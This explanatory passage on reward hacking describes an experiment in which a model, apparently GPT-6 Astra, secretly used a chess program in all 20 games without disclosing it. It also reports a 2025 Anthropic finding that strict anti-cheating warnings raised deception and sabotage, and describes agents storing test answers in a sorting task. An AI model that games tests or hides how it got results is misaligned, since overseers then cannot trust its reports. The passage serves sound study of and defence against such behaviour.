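Some apparent cheating comes from instructions with two reasonable readings. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess after being told that the task would evaluate "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used no chess program in the next five games. The definition clearly changed the behavior, though with only five games, the true rate of chess program use could still be as high as about 45 percent.

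Instructions against cheating can backfire if developers use them during training. In Anthropic's 2025 study, strict warnings led to far more of the wider misbehavior, while telling the model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. The researchers think this is because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses such permission in real training as a backstop for cheats it fails to catch. Permission reduces the wider misbehavior, but the reward still favors programs that pass the tests without doing the job.

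Developers could go on patching forever if they only add one example for each trick they discover. In the sorting case, the agent can store the answer to each new example, but checking the two requirements on random lists catches practically every program that relies on stored answers. Developers can therefore get more from a failure by asking which requirement the test was supposed to represent and testing that requirement directly. Nobody can write down every requirement for a large software project, so someone still has to review the code that passes.
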